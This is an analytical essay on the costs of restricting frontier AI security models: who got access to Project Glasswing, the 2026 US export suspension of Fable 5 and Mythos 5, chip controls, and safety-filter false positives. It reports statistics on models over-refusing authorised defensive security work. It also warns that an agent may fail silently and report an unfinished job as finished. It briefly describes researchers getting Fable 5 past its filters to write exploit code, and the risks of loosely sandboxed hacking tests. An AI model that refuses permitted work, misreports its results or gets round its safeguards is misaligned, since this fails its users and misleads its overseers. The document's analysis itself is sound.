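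His argument about equipment is stronger. He cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and Anthropic's terms bar Huawei from using Mythos. An African telephone company could therefore join Project Glasswing and still depend on equipment whose maker cannot use the model to check it. Outside researchers can still look for flaws in Chinese products, and Mosk found that more of them received credit for doing so after the launch. But the first evidence of attacks on those products appears a median of 175 days after the flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for members' products, so an operator may be under attack for months before anyone notices.

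Access would also achieve little without people to use it. Gorsky cites counts from 2023 of 8,352 cybersecurity professionals in Nigeria and 482,985 in the United States. He also raises Africa's lack of computing power. The continent has under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, but this matters less because members reach Mythos over the internet, through Anthropic or a cloud company, and do not need their own data centre.

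### The case for a small circle

Some of those left out accepted the restriction. Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, told journalists in April that everyone was trying to get access but that "it's right that access is limited for now", according to TechCentral. He said this when European banks seemed to be days or weeks away from getting access, and he might have been less patient in July.

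Developers restrict access mainly because a model that can find security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending it. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

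Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access, both to keep competition fair and to prevent misuse. He wanted access for institutions, not the general public, so his disagreement with Sewing was narrower than it sounds. They differed on how many organisations a developer can safely admit. Each additional organisation brings more accounts that an intruder could steal and more employees who could misuse the model, which is a good reason to limit the number.

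The division of places between countries is harder to justify. By late April, JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Bank of America had the model, while senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European bank that did, although Deutsche Bank, for example, is also large and closely supervised. In June, Fifth Third, an American regional bank, received an invitation, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026). An American company may find it easier to vet American banks, but that would justify a delay of weeks, and euro zone banks waited at least three months. Some banks without access questioned whether JPMorganChase had been given an advantage.

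A shortage of people to make repairs is another reason to start with a few organisations. CyberScoop reported that three security groups, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, had concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. If repairs are the bottleneck, it makes sense to begin with companies whose patches fix a flaw for millions of users. But a bank that cannot repair a flaw quickly may still be able to disconnect the affected system or watch it more closely, if it knows about the flaw.

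### Who did the repairs, and who paid

Much of the repair work fell on the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the flaws of high or critical severity had reached these stages:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---:|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, nearly all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
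| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic and six security firms did part of the work by reproducing each flaw, checking whether a fix already existed and writing a detailed report. Some maintainers preferred to get the findings straight away, and received 1,129 unchecked reports of all severities. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

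Maintainers would have had this work without the restriction, and probably more of it. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, thousands of users would have sent in reports, many of them unchecked, and criminals would have used the model to search the same code. Most of the maintainers' burden therefore comes from machines that find flaws easily, rather than from the restriction. Their claim to payment rests instead on the unpaid work they do to protect the large companies that use their code, including several members of Project Glasswing.

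Besides usage credits of up to $100 million, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. Of that, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits for using the model were worth up to 25 times the cash given to help maintainers respond. They went to organisations that already had access, including some of the world's richest companies, and a bank that was left out got none.

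The $4 million in cash is small compared with the work needed. Anthropic expected the flaws it had already found in open-source code to include nearly 3,900 of high or critical severity. Divided evenly, the money would provide about $1,000 for each of these. If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, that pays for ten hours to understand a flaw, write a patch, test it and release it. The organisations would not divide the money that way, and maintainers could also apply to Anthropic for access to its models, which can write patches. Still, ten hours seems little for the harder flaws, and there are thousands of less serious ones to fix as well.

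The early results suggest the aid was too small. By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches because most of the usual 90-day repair period remained, and it was probably missing some that maintainers had released without announcing them. But it also admitted that the low number reflected "a genuine problem" and that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Companies using its Claude Security product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code with their own staff.

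In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund is nearly nine times the size of the original donation but, like that donation, takes the form of credits. Credits can help a maintainer draft and test a patch, but they will not pay for the time spent reviewing it.

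Mosk found that repairs did not slow down, but his finding covers only flaws that had been fixed and disclosed. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, while his estimates imply about 470 extra disclosures a month. The first figure covers some 50 organisations and the second only 13, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a large backlog of flaws known to the finders remains in the software people use.

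## When governments cut off foreign users or limit chip exports

Anthropic decided who could join Project Glasswing. In June 2026 the US government took over that kind of decision from the company, and for two weeks no customer anywhere could use Anthropic's two newest models.

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less heavily filtered Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government then learned of their report.

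Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reported that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance but did not explain what the danger was.

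An export order could cover people inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a shipment to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition of a foreign person covers everyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, along with organisations not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's offices as well as to a bank in Frankfurt.

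The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign, a hastily built check that caught 99% of foreign users would still have let a million through. Because the company risked prosecution for letting any foreigner in, and blocking Americans broke no export law, the safe course was to switch both models off for everyone. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

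Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Scientific American, in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, that the government's "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". The way the order ended gives his view some support, because the government approved American organisations by name even though the order had never forbidden Americans to use the models. A more mundane explanation is that almost every large American company employs foreigners, so Anthropic could hardly serve one without a licence.

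Lutnick could have written a narrower order. His letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a group of countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. The department had also concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software over the internet did not count as an export. An order limited to the listed countries would have spared customers in Canada and Europe, but a Russian agency could have evaded it more easily through a front company in Germany.

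Allies had no obvious advocate when the department drafted the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State Department reviews ordinary export licence applications, but this order did not need its formal approval.

The two sides disagree about how much danger the order averted. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says every model it tested, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, the suspension provided very little protection. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this finding,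 and Kessler said the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risk.

### Who got access back first

Large American organisations regained access first. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed organisations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500, were to regain access, according to a single unnamed source in a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post as *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5, the version for everyone else, returned worldwide on 1 July, the day after the controls ended. As of 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other American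 and foreign partners.

After the second letter, access depended more on a person's employer than on nationality. A French engineer at an American power company on the government's list was eligible to use Mythos 5, while an American lawyer working alone could not use even Fable 5. The government had a decent reason to start with the organisations on the list, since Anthropic described them as running and defending critical infrastructure. But power companies and hospitals abroad do that too. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time, so even the organisations on it could not count on keeping access to the model.

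Allied governments meanwhile sought wider access to US AI models. Representatives of several countries discussed it with Lutnick at the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian on 15 June, according to diplomatic sources cited in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. They discussed admitting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, but the sources did not report an agreement. Such a scheme would help the countries represented at the dinner and the companies they vouch for. A small country outside the G7 would depend on someone else to propose it.

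### Losses, refunds and contracts

No total for customers' losses has come to light. The best-documented claim comes from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reported that the company sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion also claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026).

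The word "existential" is hard to believe here, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and Legion could still use Opus 4.8. Legion lost only the difference between the two models, for less than three weeks, and any competitor that relied on Fable 5 lost it at the same time. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case didn't settle how large the loss was or whether the order was legal.

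Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5, but names none of them. Security may also have suffered. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reports that more than 100 experts were demanding a reversal by 15 June, and an open letter argued that the order would slow down the people who find and fix flaws. Nobody appears to have traced a break-in to those weeks without the model.

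Some subscribers got money back. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report based largely on users' posts, said that Anthropic offered pro-rata refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the European Union could get refunds more easily because consumer law there gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service without giving a reason. 凤凰网's Chinese report *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026) found users who had paid $220 and could recover only half. Posts like these show that some people got refunds, but not how many.

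Subscribers also received less of Fable 5 than they had expected. According to Rambler's *Пользователи оказались недовольны возвращением ИИ Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had promised two weeks of the model with a subscription. They got about three days before the order and seven after it, and Anthropic capped the last seven at half the weekly usage limit. If the original offer carried the full limit, they received the equivalent of about 6.5 days instead of 14.

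Business customers had extra work. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool that could call the two models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically, and to disable or reroute it. It also advised them to record when access stopped and which model replaced it. Companies with foreign staff had to work out who could reach the models indirectly, such as through a sales platform. Anthropic's shutdown had made most of this checking unnecessary for the moment, but companies could not know whether the models would return with restrictions based on nationality.

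Customers bear most of these losses. Solicitors Journal (2026) cites research at Queen Mary University of London on the standard terms of the main AI vendors. Those terms often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside the parties' control that releases the provider from supplying the service, but the customer usually still has to pay. Large buyers can negotiate a lower fee or the right to leave without penalty, while small ones have to accept the standard terms. This may be one reason why no customer is known to have sued Anthropic over the suspension.

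### What Italy's ChatGPT ban cost

Economists measured the effects of an earlier cut-off much more closely. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, so economists could use people in the rest of Europe as a comparison group.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Like Mosk in his study of Project Glasswing, they used difference-in-differences, which removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere, such as a quiet week before Easter. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, a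 loss of about one working day per programmer, and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that get around internet blocks during this period, such as Tor, which hides a user's location. Many seem to have regained access to ChatGPT within days.

The same economists later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) and found mixed effects. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much productivity an average worker loses when a model becomes unavailable.

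In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had returns about 9% lower than less exposed ones during Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban. Losing a chatbot for four weeks can hardly have cost companies that much, so shareholders probably feared a longer ban or stricter rules. Such fears lower share prices immediately, even if they later prove unjustified.

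Italians could get around the 2023 ban by appearing to be in Switzerland, but in June 2026 disguising a location could not restore a model that Anthropic had switched off everywhere. Users in 2026 could, however, switch to another strong model. For somebody writing emails, the disruption may have lasted minutes, while a company that had built Fable 5 into its own software had to change the software and test it again.

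### When another country can cut off access

A foreign customer that thinks it could be cut off bears a cost even in years when it isn't, because it has to prepare for the possibility. Suppose a company would lose €1 million in an interruption and puts the chance of one at 10% a year. Its expected loss is €100,000 a year, so it could sensibly spend up to that amount each year on a second supplier that would prevent the entire loss.

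Before June, many European companies seem to have seen almost no chance of losing access. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, that "almost nobody took seriously" the idea that the United States could cut them off. The order raised companies' estimate of that risk, and it stayed higher after Fable 5 returned. Warner also said that no alternative was ready. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research firm Epoch AI that Nolan cites.

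European governments are already paying for more independence. The European Commission's plan for chips, data centres, cloud services and AI targets about €422 billion of investment over ten years. The Commission published the plan on 3 June, nine days before the June order, so the investment can't be counted as a cost of that order. It is better understood as a response to dependence in general, and much of it would also bring ordinary economic benefits.

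Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that if European models trail American ones by only a few percentage points, closing the gap may not justify the expense. She suggests smaller models that need less computing, and alliances with like-minded countries. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43% of businesses said that cost and performance outweighed worries about sovereignty when they decided where to run AI.

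The United States bears part of this cost too. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, fears that customers will stop relying on American companies and that Chinese companies will take the market. Swire adds that American banks depend on foreign counterparties, so an attack on a poorly defended European bank can hurt them.

### Limits on chips

A country that loses access to a foreign model can replace it with its own only if it has the chips to train and run one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 close allies and limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100 over three years. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, saying it "stifled American innovation",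 according to Harvard Law Review. Exporters still needed licences for China and dozens of other countries. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of chips a generation behind the best, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of refusing them by default.

A cap of 50,000 chips per country would have allowed India, with 1.4 billion inhabitants, one chip for every 28,000 people, and Portugal one for every 210. Most of the poorest countries would never have reached the cap, because 50,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The caps would have hurt countries that could afford large data centres and weren't on the list of allies, such as India and the Gulf states.

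Chip controls affect poorer countries indirectly. A university in Ghana that cannot afford a data centre can rent computing from one abroad, so it pays more if controls make chips scarce there. Governments could also restrict these rentals. Mayer Brown notes that the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items, and that the June order assumed the department already had this power. A country that rents computing can lose access overnight, whereas it could keep using chips it had already bought for its own data centre.

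Chip makers also bear some of the cost. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter, mainly for stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

The security case for these controls rests on chips being easier to hold back than models. A few companies make them, customs officers can count them, and nobody can copy them over the internet. Solicitors Journal points out that a frontier model usually needs a data centre to run, so even someone who stole the weights would need the resources of a large corporation or a state. A hostile agency with 10,000 chips can run about a tenth as many copies of a hacking model as one with 100,000. Controls also give software companies more time to repair flaws before hostile developers match Mythos Preview.

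This reasoning also applies to countries that threaten nobody, because a Chinese buyer can order chips through a front company in Malaysia or rent them there. But it justifies checks on who uses the chips more than a single cap for every country outside a small group. The time gained may also be short. Solicitors Journal notes that open models, which anyone can download, often overtake larger closed ones within several months and need much less hardware.

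How much the controls achieve depends on enforcement. The bureau that runs them has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. When Kessler testified in July, the bureau had added no company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies cited by S&P Global. Weak enforcement leaves most of the burden on honest buyers, who pose the least danger, because they still fill in the forms that smugglers ignore.

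### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is the number of training calculations above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess the model's dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26.

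The time a developer needs to reach a threshold depends on how many chips it has:

days = threshold ÷ (chips × calculations per chip per second × 86,400)

An H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second in training. The Diffusion Rule let a buyer order up to about 1,700 of them without using any of its country's cap. With that many, a developer would need about 170 days to perform 10^25 calculations. With 50,000, it would need about 6 days, or 58 days to reach 10^26.

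Most developers in poor countries therefore fall below the threshold and escape the duties, which is an advantage of thresholds over rules that apply to everyone. Their countries can still lose out if developers above the threshold leave. If a small country wrote its own rule and compliance cost a foreign developer $2 million a year, the developer would lose money by staying if it earned less than that there. It could easily recover the same $2 million in the European Union, a market of 450 million people. Small countries can avoid the problem by accepting tests done elsewhere, but then they rely on foreign regulators as well as foreign models.

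## Lawful users blocked by safety filters

Unlike compute thresholds, which apply to a few developers, a safety filter checks every customer's requests. Most customers never notice the filter, but it burdens people whose lawful work resembles an attack. These people can far outnumber the attackers.

### Why an accurate filter blocks mostly lawful requests

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 questions about computer security, of which 1,000 are malicious and the rest are lawful. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious questions and 1% of the lawful ones would block 950 malicious questions and 9,990 lawful ones, or about 10.5 lawful questions for each malicious one.

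A filter that blocks 95% of malicious questions and 1% of lawful ones can still block more lawful questions than malicious ones, because lawful questions are far more common. If 1,000 of a million questions were malicious, the filter would block 950 malicious questions and 9,990 lawful ones. If 10,000 were malicious, it would block 9,500 malicious questions and 9,900 lawful ones, which is nearly one to one.

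The filter can still be worth using. Suppose each wrongful block costs a user $20 in lost time, and answering a harmful request has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 million of damage. The filter then costs lawful users $199,800 and prevents an expected $950,000 of damage. It breaks even when answering a harmful request would cause about $210 of expected damage, and a request that might help someone build a biological weapon could easily exceed that. But this assumes that blocked attackers give up. If 80% of them get the same help from another model, the filter prevents only $190,000 of expected damage, slightly less than it costs lawful users.

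A developer also has to decide how strict to make the filter. Suppose a stricter version stops 97% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 3% of lawful ones:

| Filter | Harmful requests stopped | Lawful requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 950 | 9,990 |
| Stricter | 970 | 29,970 |
| Difference | 20 | 19,980 |

If every blocked attacker gives up, the change prevents another $20,000 of damage and costs lawful users another $399,600. The stricter filter still looks worthwhile overall, because it prevents $970,000 of damage at a cost of $599,400. A developer that compares only the totals can easily make its filter too strict, especially when other people bear the cost.

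### Measured refusal rates

The measured rates are low when averaged over all of a chatbot's traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding a filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a test on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, or by about 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a newer filter flagged 0.05% of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic ran that filter in a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording what a system would do without letting it act.

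At that rate, a million ordinary queries would produce 500 blocks. The figure includes justified blocks as well as mistakes, so it doesn't give the ratio of lawful to harmful requests among those blocked. The rate could also be much higher for a few users. If 1% of queries concerned biology or chemistry and all the blocks fell on those, the filter would block one in 20 of them.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, also give the rate at which a model refuses harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The rates in 2025 were 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Opus 4.5's refusals were mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

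Fable 5 had a much more noticeable filter. The model itself seldom refused harmless prompts in the areas covered by Anthropic's standard safety tests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, but a separate filter sent many requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* said this happened in under 5% of sessions and acknowledged that some of the requests would be harmless. A rate per session is usually higher than a rate per query because one session can contain many queries. If each query had a 0.1% chance of triggering the filter, a session of 50 queries would have about a 4.9% chance.

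Outside testers found higher rates because they asked harder questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These subjects are far more common in benchmarks than in everyday use, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to an average customer's experience. The Vals AI figure is more relevant to a working biologist.

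Anthropic had chosen this breadth deliberately. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that starting with a very broad biology filter let the company offer Fable 5 while it continued its work. Biologists therefore bore much of the burden of giving everyone else the model sooner. They were no worse off than if Anthropic had delayed the release, since they could still use Opus 4.8, but they fell behind colleagues in other fields.

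Later filters made fewer mistakes. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reports that filter triggers on one benchmark fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5, with little change in resistance to attack. This suggests that many of the earlier blocks added little protection. However, Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin. Its filter made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but was more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. In one set of coding tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

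All these rates can go out of date quickly. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by the anonymous tester seconds0, points out that the filter runs on a server and can change even when the model stays the same. A security team that tests its tools in March cannot be sure they will still work in an emergency in June.

### Who is blocked most

Some of the best-documented cases involve security staff. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from authorised defensive work, so every refusal was a mistake. The three models tested refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open model, 6.6%.

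The refusals mainly affected the most urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 18.9% of those about responding to an incident, but none about reading logs. The overall rate includes vague answers and suggestions to consult a professional as well as outright refusals, all of which the researchers identified by matching patterns in the text. All three models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

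Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, against 11.2% for other prompts. The overall refusal rate implies that only about one prompt in 20 contained such a word, so roughly seven in eight refusals involved prompts without one. Campbell and colleagues could predict refusals much better from a prompt's overall meaning than from these words. Defenders and attackers discuss the same things, so changing a list of forbidden words would not separate them.

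Saying that the work was authorised did not help either. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. The overall refusal rate implies that only about 140 prompts mentioned authorisation, and students may have mentioned it more often when the task was sensitive. Developers have good reason to distrust such claims, because attackers can make them too.

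Refusals may do more harm when an AI agent is doing the work. A person who is refused can do the task by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and report the job as finished, leaving the system exposed.

Tests of Fable 5 show that biologists also have a high rate of blocked requests. The measurements above sort requests by subject rather than by the person asking, so they cannot show whether clinicians are blocked more often than laboratory scientists, or speakers of one language or dialect more often than speakers of another. A hospital doctor treating a patient exposed to a nerve agent needs some of the same facts as a poisoner, and needs them most urgently.

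### The forensic work that commercial models refused

Security investigators often have to show a model an attacker's commands. Filters can react to this material even if the investigator's question is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, after the OpenAI test broke into its systems. The company wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the intruder had done, which passwords and keys it had touched, and which actions were decoys. Its staff first tried frontier models from commercial providers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the providers' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from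 an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and its staff did in hours what would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the company had not named the American model that failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* confirms that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when OpenAI's teams got in touch.

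Hugging Face seems to have lost only some time, though it did not say how much. It also gained some privacy, because the attack data and the credentials mentioned in it never left its systems. But Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it had the machines and staff to run one itself. A dental practice with one outside technician would have had much more trouble. The company advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, which means paying in advance for something they may never need. It also said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

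thezvi blames Hugging Face for not seeking an exemption from the filters beforehand. He assumes that the model was Claude, which Hugging Face has not confirmed, but his criticism is fair for a company of its size. It is less fair to a small business that first learns of the exemption when it finds an intruder on a Saturday night and cannot wait two days for approval.

Restrictions can also reduce a developer's ability to detect misuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards systems that nobody monitors. The paper is about limits on open models, but the same reasoning applies to filters. Hugging Face did no harm by moving its investigation to its own machines, but an attacker who does the same escapes the provider's monitoring.

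### Verification for individuals

Checking who users are makes it reasonable to loosen a filter for them. Suppose vetted professionals send 100,000 of the million questions in the first example, and only five of these are malicious. The original filter would stop about five malicious questions and 1,000 lawful ones, or roughly 210 lawful questions for each malicious one, which would make it much harder to justify for this group.

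OpenAI and Anthropic both offer such exemptions for security work, but individuals can get only the lowest tier. Anthropic's tier for individuals, Defense Access, requires a paid plan and covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Penetration testing requires a higher tier that is open only to organisations. A small testing firm can qualify with a recent credit for a published flaw or with professional accreditation. If it has neither, it must have been registered for at least a year, provide evidence of recent client work and employ at least two certified testers, which someone who works alone cannot do.

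Anthropic's approval process for client work is also a problem for freelancers. Basic approval covers work on a user's own systems and independent searches for flaws, but work for customers needs separate approval. On the application, Anthropic asks for the name and title of the company officer who signs off, which suits a consultancy better than someone who works alone. Anthropic has a reason to ask, since a company has more to lose than a freelancer does if someone misuses the access.

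To join OpenAI's Daybreak programme, individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through "know your customer" screening, of the kind banks use. Those accepted get Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on several models but not the newest. OpenAI says that Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard filters at this level. Only Daybreak Red loosens them, and individuals cannot apply for it.

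These requirements take more time per user for a freelancer than for a company. If an application took ten hours, a firm using all 75 places in Anthropic's penetration-testing tier would spend eight minutes per user, while a freelancer would spend all ten hours unpaid. The security key is easier to justify, because a stolen account with loosened filters would be valuable to a criminal.

Some people cannot qualify at all. OpenAI offers Daybreak only in some regions and only to people aged 18 or over. If an applicant fails verification, its support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could force the organisation to hand over access. Its biology filters stay on at every tier of its security programme, so the programme does not help biologists.

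An approved user can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI admitted that a technical error in its verification process had removed some individuals' Daybreak Blue access. It apologised and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. One user reported in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that they had been approved for more than a month, reapplied as instructed and then learned they were ineligible. Another reported in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that their work account could not use the required security setting and that they failed verification with a new personal account. Two forum complaints do not show how often this happens. A freelancer who loses access this way has no employer to press the case with OpenAI.

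The process can also work well. The security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It considers the original block correct, and infers from early approvals that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or published security flaws. If so, newcomers may need the tools to produce the work that would earn them access.

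OpenAI's terms also require an approved organisation to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the organisation's access in breach of the rules and a third party makes a claim. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The usual cap on the customer's liability doesn't apply. A large bank can insure against such a claim, but it could bankrupt a small security firm. OpenAI's subsidies may ease the cost of access for some. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* is aimed at critical infrastructure, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, but it does not guarantee them credits or mention freelancers with paying clients.

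Security researchers have faced a similar problem before and got the rules changed. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its control list. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) recount in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the controls hindered routine work such as sharing information about security flaws across borders. Researchers, bug-bounty platforms and large vendors protested between 2015 and 2017. The United States declined to apply the rule as first written, and the rule's scope was later narrowed. Freelancers had powerful allies because the rule also hindered large companies, but they may have fewer now that those companies can apply for their own access tiers.

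## Outsiders harmed when a test is not contained

Developers often switch off their safety filters when they test how well a model can hack, because a filtered model would seem less capable than it is. The sandbox is then the main protection for outsiders. Strict isolation costs money and slows research, and a sealed test may reveal little about how a model would behave on the real internet. Testers can therefore benefit from looser isolation, but the owners of any system the model can reach bear the remaining risk, usually without knowing about the test.

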